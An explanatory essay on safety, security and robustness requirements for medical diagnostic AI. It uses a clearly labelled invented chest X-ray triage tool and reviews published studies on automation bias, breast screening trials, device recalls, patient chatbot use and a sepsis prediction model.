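# Safety, security and robustness as joint requirements for AI in medical diagnosis and other high-consequence uses

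## What the three requirements mean for a diagnostic AI

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help diagnose patients, for example with software that looks for signs of disease in medical images. Such software can harm a patient when its answer is wrong, when somebody attacks it, or when it receives an input its makers did not prepare it for. Protection against these failures is usually called safety, security and robustness, respectively, and governments and standards bodies now ask for all three together.

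Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain. He has a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, which means that air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and the lung can no longer expand fully. A radiographer X-rays his chest, and a program checks the film for signs of collapse so that the radiologist, who interprets the images, can read the urgent ones first. The program doesn't flag his film, so the film waits in the queue. This could have happened in several ways. The program may have missed a thin rim of air at the top of the lung on a sharp, genuine film. Someone may have broken into the hospital's image store and altered the file, so that the program correctly read an image that no longer showed the collapse. Or the man may have moved during the exposure, and the blur hid the edge of the lung from a program trained on sharp films.

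In each case the man waits with an untreated collapsed lung, but the hospital would need a different remedy. More and better training X-rays might help the AI detect the thin rim of air, but they would not keep an intruder out of the image store. That would take tighter access controls, which would not fix the blur.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people. Harm here means injury or damage to health, and risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. No diagnostic method, human or machine, finds every case, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefit.

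Security means protecting a system and its data against deliberate, unauthorised access, change or disruption. Its three conventional aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability, as listed in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's summary of US guidance. In a hospital, confidentiality means that patient data stay private. Integrity means that images and results stay unaltered, so the altered X-ray is a failure of integrity. Availability means that the service stays usable.

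Robustness is the ability to keep performing adequately when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review article, narrows this for medical images, describing a robust model as one that keeps its diagnostic performance under "input variations that do not alter the underlying pathology". Blur is one such variation. The man's lung is collapsed whether the film is blurred or sharp, and a robust program would still flag it.

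Safety concerns what happens to people, security concerns deliberate, unauthorized acts, and robustness concerns performance when conditions change. A single event can therefore fall under more than one of them. Altering the file is a breach of security even if nobody is harmed, and it becomes a safety failure too once it delays the man's treatment. Whether any one of the three guarantees another is disputed.

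### Where the grouping comes from

Internationally, the grouping of safety, security and robustness goes back to the 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the OECD presents as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", from planning and data collection to retirement. In normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, they should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks".

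The 2019 OECD text mentioned only "unreasonable safety risk". The May 2024 revision added security risks and called for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Giardini and Fritz (2024) point out in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* that the same revision moved risk management and traceability (records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system) from Principle 1.4 to the principle on accountability. The principles are not legally binding, though 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them by the time of the update, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

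The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a page of commentary, defines robustness more broadly than the definition above, as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, "including digital security risks". An intruder in the image store would therefore count as an adverse condition, as blur does. The commentary also calls the three issues "interlinked" and gives the example of connected cars, whose physical safety can depend on their digital security. This broader definition is defensible, but "the system was not robust" could then refer to a failure on either the blurred film or the altered one, and a hospital would need more information to know what to fix.

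The British version builds openly on the OECD's. The UK government's March 2023 white paper (a statement of planned policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply. The first, "Safety, security and robustness", calls for AI to "function in a robust, secure and safe way" at every stage of its life cycle, with risks "continually identified, assessed and managed". Safety had been a separate principle in an earlier policy paper, but the government merged it with the other two "given the significant overlap between these concepts".

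The overlap between safety, security and robustness is a good reason to handle them together but a weaker reason to treat them as one thing, and British policy did not do so. The UK government's follow-up guidance, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), says that regulators applying the principle would need to define what the three terms mean in their own fields. It also stresses that the principles are voluntary. The medical regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took up the principle in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024). It added that AI with a medical purpose is very likely a medical device, which brings its own legal duties.

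Both texts leave their central terms open. They don't specify how many missed patients would be "unreasonable" or how well a system must work to "function appropriately". Nobody can answer these questions for AI in general, but a hospital can at least start to answer them for a particular tool by counting, for example, the patients it misses.

### An invented tool and its figures

Suppose a group of hospitals buys a program of the kind that failed the man with chest pain. This example and its figures are invented. The program's maker offers it only to flag suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those films first. The program only changes the order of the queue, so a radiologist still reads films without a flag, but later. A system's intended use is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which its maker offers it.

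The tool takes in a single X-ray, which a computer stores as a grid of brightness values. It learned from a large collection of past films that radiologists had labelled as showing a collapsed lung or not. Training adjusted the model's internal numbers until its answers matched those labels as closely as possible. The tool outputs a score for how likely a collapse is, and flags the film if the score passes a threshold. Nobody writes down a rule for what a collapsed lung looks like. The UK government regards this as one of the features that set AI apart for regulators, because systems that infer patterns from data can be hard to explain, predict or control, with potentially serious implications where someone's health is at stake.

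The hospitals take 100,000 chest X-rays a year, each of a different patient for simplicity, and 1,000 of those patients have a collapsed lung. A year's work then looks like this (invented figures):

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| All films | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Here it is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and the tool misses the other 100, about two a week. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool does not flag. Here it is 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%. The remaining 5% are false alarms, which come to 4,950 people because so many patients do not have the disease.

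A radiologist who opens a flagged film wants to know how likely it is that this patient has a collapsed lung. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Here it is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. Roughly six flags in every seven are false because the disease is rare, which surprises many people who have just heard that a tool is "90% sensitive and 95% specific". If the same tool worked in a unit where one patient in ten had a collapsed lung, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, its positive predictive value would be about 67%. A maker therefore cannot promise a positive predictive value without knowing which patients the tool will see.

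Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the chosen threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 100 missed patients but raise more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to leave a patient with a collapsed lung waiting in the queue than to move a healthy patient's film to the front.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a diagnostic tool. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values. On a simple count, the invented tool gets 94,950 of 100,000 films right, or about 95%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99% but miss every one of the 1,000 patients. This is one reason to look at false positives and false negatives separately, and the rates of both are among the measures NIST recommends. NIST also asks for realistic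 test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

According to *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, evaluators do not usually test medical models prospectively (on new patients as they arrive) or under real clinical working conditions. Published performance figures therefore don't reflect many of the disturbances that occur in a working hospital. If a manufacturer quoted 90% sensitivity, a buyer could usefully ask which films were used to measure it.

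In the invented hospitals, 80% of the films come from fixed machines in the X-ray department. The other 20%, or 20,000 films, come from portable scanners that staff wheel to the bedsides of patients too ill to move, and they include 200 of the 1,000 cases. The baseline assumes that the tool works equally well on both kinds of film, missing 20 of the 200 portable cases and 80 of the 800 others. The overall sensitivity of 90% cannot confirm this. If the tool missed 80 portable cases and 20 others, its sensitivity would be 60% at the bedside and 97.5% elsewhere, but still 90% overall. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, warns that aggregate accuracy may hide systematic failure in some groups of patients. The remedy is to report results for each group before the tool goes into use.

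### What makes a setting high-consequence

A level of error that is trivial in one use can be intolerable in another. The UK government argues, for example, that a chatbot sorting customer requests for an online clothing shop should not be regulated in the same way as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The sector alone does not determine the risk. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery in a power station may be fairly low-risk, even though the power station is critical infrastructure.

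Three features together determine, or nearly determine, whether a use is high-consequence: errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, there is little time to correct them, and people rely on the output without being able to check it. Each is a matter of degree. A model that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray works with much the same kind of image as one that detects a collapsed lung, but there are often months to catch a wrong estimate of bone age. A collapsed lung may not allow that time. In the most dangerous form, air keeps building up in the chest until it presses on the heart and large veins, and the patient can die within minutes unless someone releases it.

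Reliance is the least obvious of the three features because a radiologist looks at every flagged film and can dismiss a false alarm. But nobody checks the unflagged films at the moment when it matters. About 99.9% of them (94,050 out of 94,150) are free of collapsed lung, so staff have good reason to trust a missing flag, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the 100 films that the tool missed. The UK government also describes automated triage systems that suggest likely causes and treatments "either to a medical professional or straight to a patient", and the patient will usually have no way to tell good advice from bad.

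AI may still be worth using in a high-consequence setting. Regulators told the UK government that a risk assessment for AI should also consider the failure to use it, and the invented hospitals illustrate why. Without the tool, all 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung wait in the ordinary queue. The tool moves 900 of them to the front, but the other 100 may wait somewhat longer, as may patients with other urgent conditions, because 4,950 false alarms are now ahead of them.

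## Safety: how a wrong output becomes harm to a patient

When an AI tool fails to flag the X-ray of a man with chest pain, he comes to harm only if the film waits to be read, staff overlook that he is getting worse, and his lung deteriorates in the meantime. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, divides such a path into a hazard, a sequence of events, a hazardous situation and a harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, refers makers of AI products to this standard in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

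A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the invented tool, one hazard is a missing flag on a film that shows a collapsed lung. The sequence of events is what must happen before the hazard can affect a patient. In this case, the film keeps its ordinary place in the queue, flagged films move ahead of it, and nobody looks at it early. The hazardous situation is the circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard. Here, a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is waiting among patients whom staff consider non-urgent. The harm is the injury that may follow, with consequences ranging from a longer hospital stay to death.

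The division is useful because staff can interrupt the path at several points. A nurse who checks the man's oxygen level every 15 minutes may catch his decline before it becomes dangerous, even though the model missed his collapse.

A diagnostic tool can harm a patient without malfunctioning. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one collapsed lung in ten even when it works as designed, so a maker who looked only for crashes and bugs would overlook its most important hazard. The FDA guidance repeats a 1996 rule that makers should look for hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", including those from user error.

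### Counting the harm

ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The invented tool misses 100 patients in 100,000 films, so P1 is 0.001. Suppose the delay harms one in ten of the missed patients, so P2 is 0.1. The probability of harm, P, is the product of P1 and P2, which is 0.0001, or one film in 10,000. The tool's misses therefore harm about 10 patients a year.

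A maker can estimate P1 by running the tool on films that experts have already labelled. P2 is harder to estimate because somebody would have to follow up the missed patients and judge which of them the delay had hurt, and no hospital could ethically keep patients waiting to find out. P2 depends mostly on the hospital. The same 100 misses would harm 2 patients a year if radiologists read every film within the hour and P2 fell to 0.02, but 30 if unflagged films sat overnight and P2 rose to 0.3.

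Risk combines probability with severity, so the calculation has to be repeated for each level of severity. If one in a hundred missed patients died from the delay (an invented figure), P2 for death would be 0.01, and one of the 10 patients harmed each year would die.

The tool could still reduce harm overall, even with ten patients harmed. If waiting in the ordinary queue harmed one in ten of all 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 100 would be harmed each year without the tool. The tool would then prevent about 90 injuries a year, on the generous assumption that reading the 900 flagged films first averts all harm from delay.

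False alarms can also harm patients. Radiologists will dismiss nearly all of the 4,950 a year, but if they wrongly accepted one in 500 (an invented rate), about 10 patients a year would be treated for a collapsed lung they did not have. That treatment often means passing a tube through the chest wall, which can cause bleeding or infection. In breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of false positives.

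About 14 false alarms a day jump the queue, and at two minutes a film they put almost half an hour of reading ahead of everyone else. The radiologists would have read these films anyway, so the total work stays the same and the new order doesn't harm most patients. It harms those with an urgent condition that the tool doesn't look for, such as a perforated bowel, which can also show on a chest X-ray.

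### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe, because P2 depends on what people do. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to assess users' tasks, from installing the device to interpreting its results, and treats missing or unclear information as a risk in its own right. For example, a junior doctor might take the absence of a flag to mean "no collapsed lung", when it means only that the score fell below the threshold.

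A radiologist eventually reads every unflagged film in the hypothetical hospitals, and should find the collapses that the tool missed. This safeguard weakens if the absence of a flag makes the radiologist less watchful. Psychologists call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. As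 Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not measure how the same radiologists performed without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the cases.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the British breast screening programme to read 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when readers had AI support.

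This result matters for the invented tool because its most dangerous output is also a missing flag. If radiologists relaxed in the same way over unflagged films, some collapses that would have been found late would not be found at all. P2 might double to 0.2, and the same 100 misses would then harm 20 patients.

Still, the study had only 10 readers, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than ordinary screening would produce. Wrong prompts also did not always hurt, as readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that makers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves. They added that this should not lead to more prompts, because readers spent 34 seconds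 on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

One proposed remedy is for the AI to show its reasons, but this does not reliably help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. This fell to 18% when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

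Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake by disregarding good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model (a program that generates text) and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. A hospital that bought the model because of how it scored alone would have seen almost none of that advantage.

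### Patients who ask a language model

Unlike radiologists, members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually lack the training to question its answer, and they also have to decide what to tell it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

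When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then dropped many of the correct suggestions. A model typically offered about two conditions, of which roughly a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When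 two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. But they were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues' finding about testing is less likely to become outdated. Neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how the models would perform with real users, so a developer would need to test a new model with people to know whether it had improved.

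### Benefit in breast screening

The best trial evidence from breast screening suggests that adding AI to medical work makes it safer, although these experiments might suggest the opposite.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, two read those with a high score, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of these examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

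*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (roughly 93). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

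The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it could be shown not to raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, which is within that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that AI support was better, because the interval includes no difference.

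Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The 80.5% is 6.4 divided by the sum of 6.4 and the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the gain in sensitivity came mostly from the additional cancers detected and less from the fall in interval cancers. If some of those additional cancers would never have made the woman ill, sensitivity overstates the benefit. The panel thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation for the additional detections, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

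The same paper reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. This would substantially benefit a programme short of radiologists even if detection had only stayed the same.

MASAI's results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Its radiologists may also have overlooked cancers that the AI failed to mark, but the trial measured the net result, and any such losses did not outweigh the gains. However, the trial tested only one way of organising the work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that the share of women called back for further tests fell by 20% when a Danish programme introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers attribute such differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. A hospital that buys the software used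 in MASAI but organises its readers differently therefore cannot assume that it will get the same results.

### Recalls of AI devices

Few AI products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. For the others, some evidence of what goes wrong after release comes from recalls, in which a maker withdraws or corrects a device because of a fault.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Makers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route lets a maker show that a device is substantially equivalent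 to one already on sale, and it does not require a prospective test on patients.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Testing on patients may have caught some of these faults earlier, but the study cannot prove this because the devices may have differed in other ways. For instance, devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but these companies' devices may also be more widely sold, and so have more users who might notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

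Recalls are a poor measure of harm to patients. Another 27 of the recall events concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which need not involve the AI, and the researchers could not count faults that a maker fixed with an ordinary software update. More importantly, a recall requires somebody to notice that a device has departed from what its maker promised. The hypothetical tool has the 90% sensitivity its maker promised, so it could harm 10 patients a year for a decade without giving anyone grounds for a recall.

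### A more accurate tool that misses different patients

Suppose the hospitals in this invented example could instead pay a doctor to glance at every film and move suspected collapses to the front of the queue. Of the 1,000 patients, the doctor would miss 150 and the tool would miss 100. Both totals include 50 patients whom both would miss. The tool would therefore catch 100 patients whom the doctor would miss, and miss 50 whom the doctor would catch (all figures invented).

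If every miss is equally dangerous, with P2 at 0.1, the tool is safer, because its misses harm 10 patients a year and the doctor's harm 15. But some misses may be more dangerous than others. Doctors tend to miss what is hard to see, such as a thin rim of air, while a model can miss a large collapse that any doctor would notice, perhaps because the film looks unlike those it was trained on. Suppose P2 is 0.04 for all 150 patients whom the doctor misses and 0.16 for the 50 whom only the tool misses. The doctor's misses then harm 6 patients a year. The tool's misses still harm 10 (2 of the patients whom both miss and 8 of those whom only the tool misses), so the tool does more harm even though it is more accurate.

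A count of errors cannot distinguish these two cases, so an evaluation should also report what kinds of patients the tool misses. Gommers and colleagues did something like this for the interval cancers in MASAI. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without it. The number that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further was 38 with AI support and 48 without it. These comparisons are only descriptive, but they give no sign that AI support replaced harmless misses with dangerous ones.

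Even when all misses are equally dangerous, 50 patients are worse off with the tool because the doctor would have caught them. No patient knows beforehand who will be among the 50, so if the tool's misses are spread evenly, everyone with a collapsed lung is better off with a 10% chance of being missed than with a 15% chance. But if the misses fall mostly on bedside films, so that sensitivity there is 60%, patients too ill to leave their beds face a 40% chance of being missed. They would be right to prefer the doctor, even though the tool misses fewer patients overall.

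The hospitals could also use both, and move a film to the front if either the doctor or the tool picks it out. Only the 50 patients whom both miss would then face a delay, which at a P2 of 0.04 would harm 2 of them a year. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of a similar arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had picked it out. This worked better than conventional reading. The invented hospitals would have to pay for both the doctor and the tool, and deal with the false alarms of both. They would also have to hide the tool's answer until the doctor had looked, since a doctor who sees no flag may stop finding the patients the tool misses.

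## Robustness: performance on poor or unfamiliar inputs

The hypothetical tool misses one collapsed lung in ten, but that figure is an average across two different kinds of film. In the X-ray department, patients usually stand against a fixed machine and hold their breath. For a portable film, a radiographer slides a plate behind a patient who may be lying in bed, breathing hard and covered in wires. If the tool learned mostly from department films, a good result on those films is weak evidence of how it will perform at the bedside.

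### What a robustness claim has to state

Nobody can check a claim that a tool is robust unless its maker states which changes the tool should withstand and how much performance it may lose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) presents requirements for checking such claims, based on 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. According to the paper, a robustness claim names the system or component under test, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain noise of a stated severity.

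The maker of the invented tool might claim that sensitivity stays at or above 85%, and specificity at or above 93%, on films from the hospitals' own portable scanners. A few hundred confirmed cases could show this to be false. If the claim left out the conditions, the maker could brighten some films slightly, find no loss and call the tool robust. The maker could also describe a fall from 90% to 70% as "continued good performance" if the claim set no minimum.

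Tolerance of poor or unfamiliar inputs has to be defined by performance, because stable output alone is not useful. A program that never flags an X-ray film gives stable output but misses every abnormality.

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. A tool for detecting collapsed lungs may cope well with blurred X-rays but fail on a sharp one of a patient lying flat, because the escaped air then tends to rise to the front of the chest instead of gathering at the top of the lung. Deliberate attacks are a harder test still, because the attacker searches for the change most likely to fool the model.

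A model can fail under ordinary conditions for several reasons. The input may be degraded, like the blurred film of the man with chest pain or a patient record with empty fields. The patients or equipment may differ from those in the training data (distribution shift). Or the model may have learned to rely on a cue that merely accompanied the disease in its training data (shortcut learning). Identifying the cause matters because retaking the X-ray fixes blur but doesn't help a model whose training data included no patients lying down.

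### Poor photographs in Thai eye clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had built a system that detected signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

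Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Its designers had set it to reject any image below a certain quality. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye.

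A model abstains when it gives no output for an input it classifies as unsuitable. The system was arguably right to abstain, since a patient wrongly told they have no disease can lose their sight. However, the clinics could not tell from its accuracy above 90% on good photographs that it would leave more than a fifth of their own photographs unread, or that somebody would have to deal with those patients.

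Later results were better. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in the Thai national screening programme, specialists checked every image from 7,651 patients. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for poor eyesight or because their images were ungradable. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The problems in the eleven clinics therefore seem to have come largely from lighting, internet connections and the arrangements for rejected images, and much less from the model misreading good photographs.

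### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

Patients' messages to a language model can also be degraded inputs. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their medical advice after changes to a message that should not matter. The researchers took 61 generated summaries of cancer patients with questions, and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum. They altered each one in nine ways, for example by adding typing errors or extra spaces, putting everything in lower case, removing signs of the patient's gender, or making the tone hesitant or dramatic. Four models then answered, and the researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

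Language models can give different answers to the same message, so a changed answer may not be due to a change in the message. The researchers therefore reran the unaltered messages to see how often the answers changed anyway, and counted only changes above that rate. Typing errors changed the advice on managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than repetition alone did. A dramatic tone, with exclamations and words such as "really" and "very", changed it about 13 points more often.

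The direction of these changes matters for safety, because advice to stay at home can be fatal. When the tone was dramatic, models switched to advising the patient to manage at home about 6.5 percentage points more often than when the same prompt was repeated, and in most of those cases clinicians had judged that the patient needed care. Typing errors made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it towards less care, since the corresponding rise was only 1 point, well within the range of chance. On average, advice to manage at home rose by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* gave this rise as 7 to 9 percent, but in the paper that figure is the rise in changed answers of either kind.

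The researchers also turned 1,333 exam-style cases into simulated conversations between a patient and a model. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average after the alterations, and by a similar amount when the model read the case as a single text.

Presentation also affects human readers. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave altered cases to 36 medical students and four models. The models changed their recommendations more than the students did when gender or style changed. The students were more sensitive to format, and recommended fewer tests and more care at home when they read a summary written by a language model. A hospital that uses a model to summarise cases for its doctors could therefore alter their decisions even if the summaries are factually correct.

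These experiments have limits. Language models wrote some of the alterations and extracted the recommendations from the answers, and clinicians' judgements were available for only some of the cases. The models tested (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) are well behind current ones. Newer models may respond more consistently, but that can't be assumed without testing, and a hospital can cheaply repeat this kind of test on the model it plans to use.

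*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that models became less accurate when parts of the patient record were missing. According to *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, removing examination findings or test results reduced accuracy the most. A doctor would also do worse without this information, so the loss of accuracy alone is not a fault in the model. The model is at fault if it answers as confidently as before when it should ask for the missing information or decline to answer.

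### A sepsis model in unfamiliar hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

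Researchers often summarise a diagnostic model's performance by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model had a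 sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in the Michigan study, which means that it missed about two-thirds of septic patients and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

Part of the gap has a cause other than distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition of when it began. The team also discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A model can look good at predicting sepsis if alerts count as successes even after treatment has started. A robustness claim therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the conditions, because otherwise two tests of the same model, both done in good faith, can give different results.

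Still, the model's performance varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, from slightly worse than guessing to good. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. One would expect this if the relation between patients' records and sepsis differs between populations. In a cancer patient, for instance, abnormal blood counts may reflect chemotherapy rather than sepsis.

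Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had done this. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The study cannot isolate the benefit of local adjustment, because Epic had also changed the type of model.

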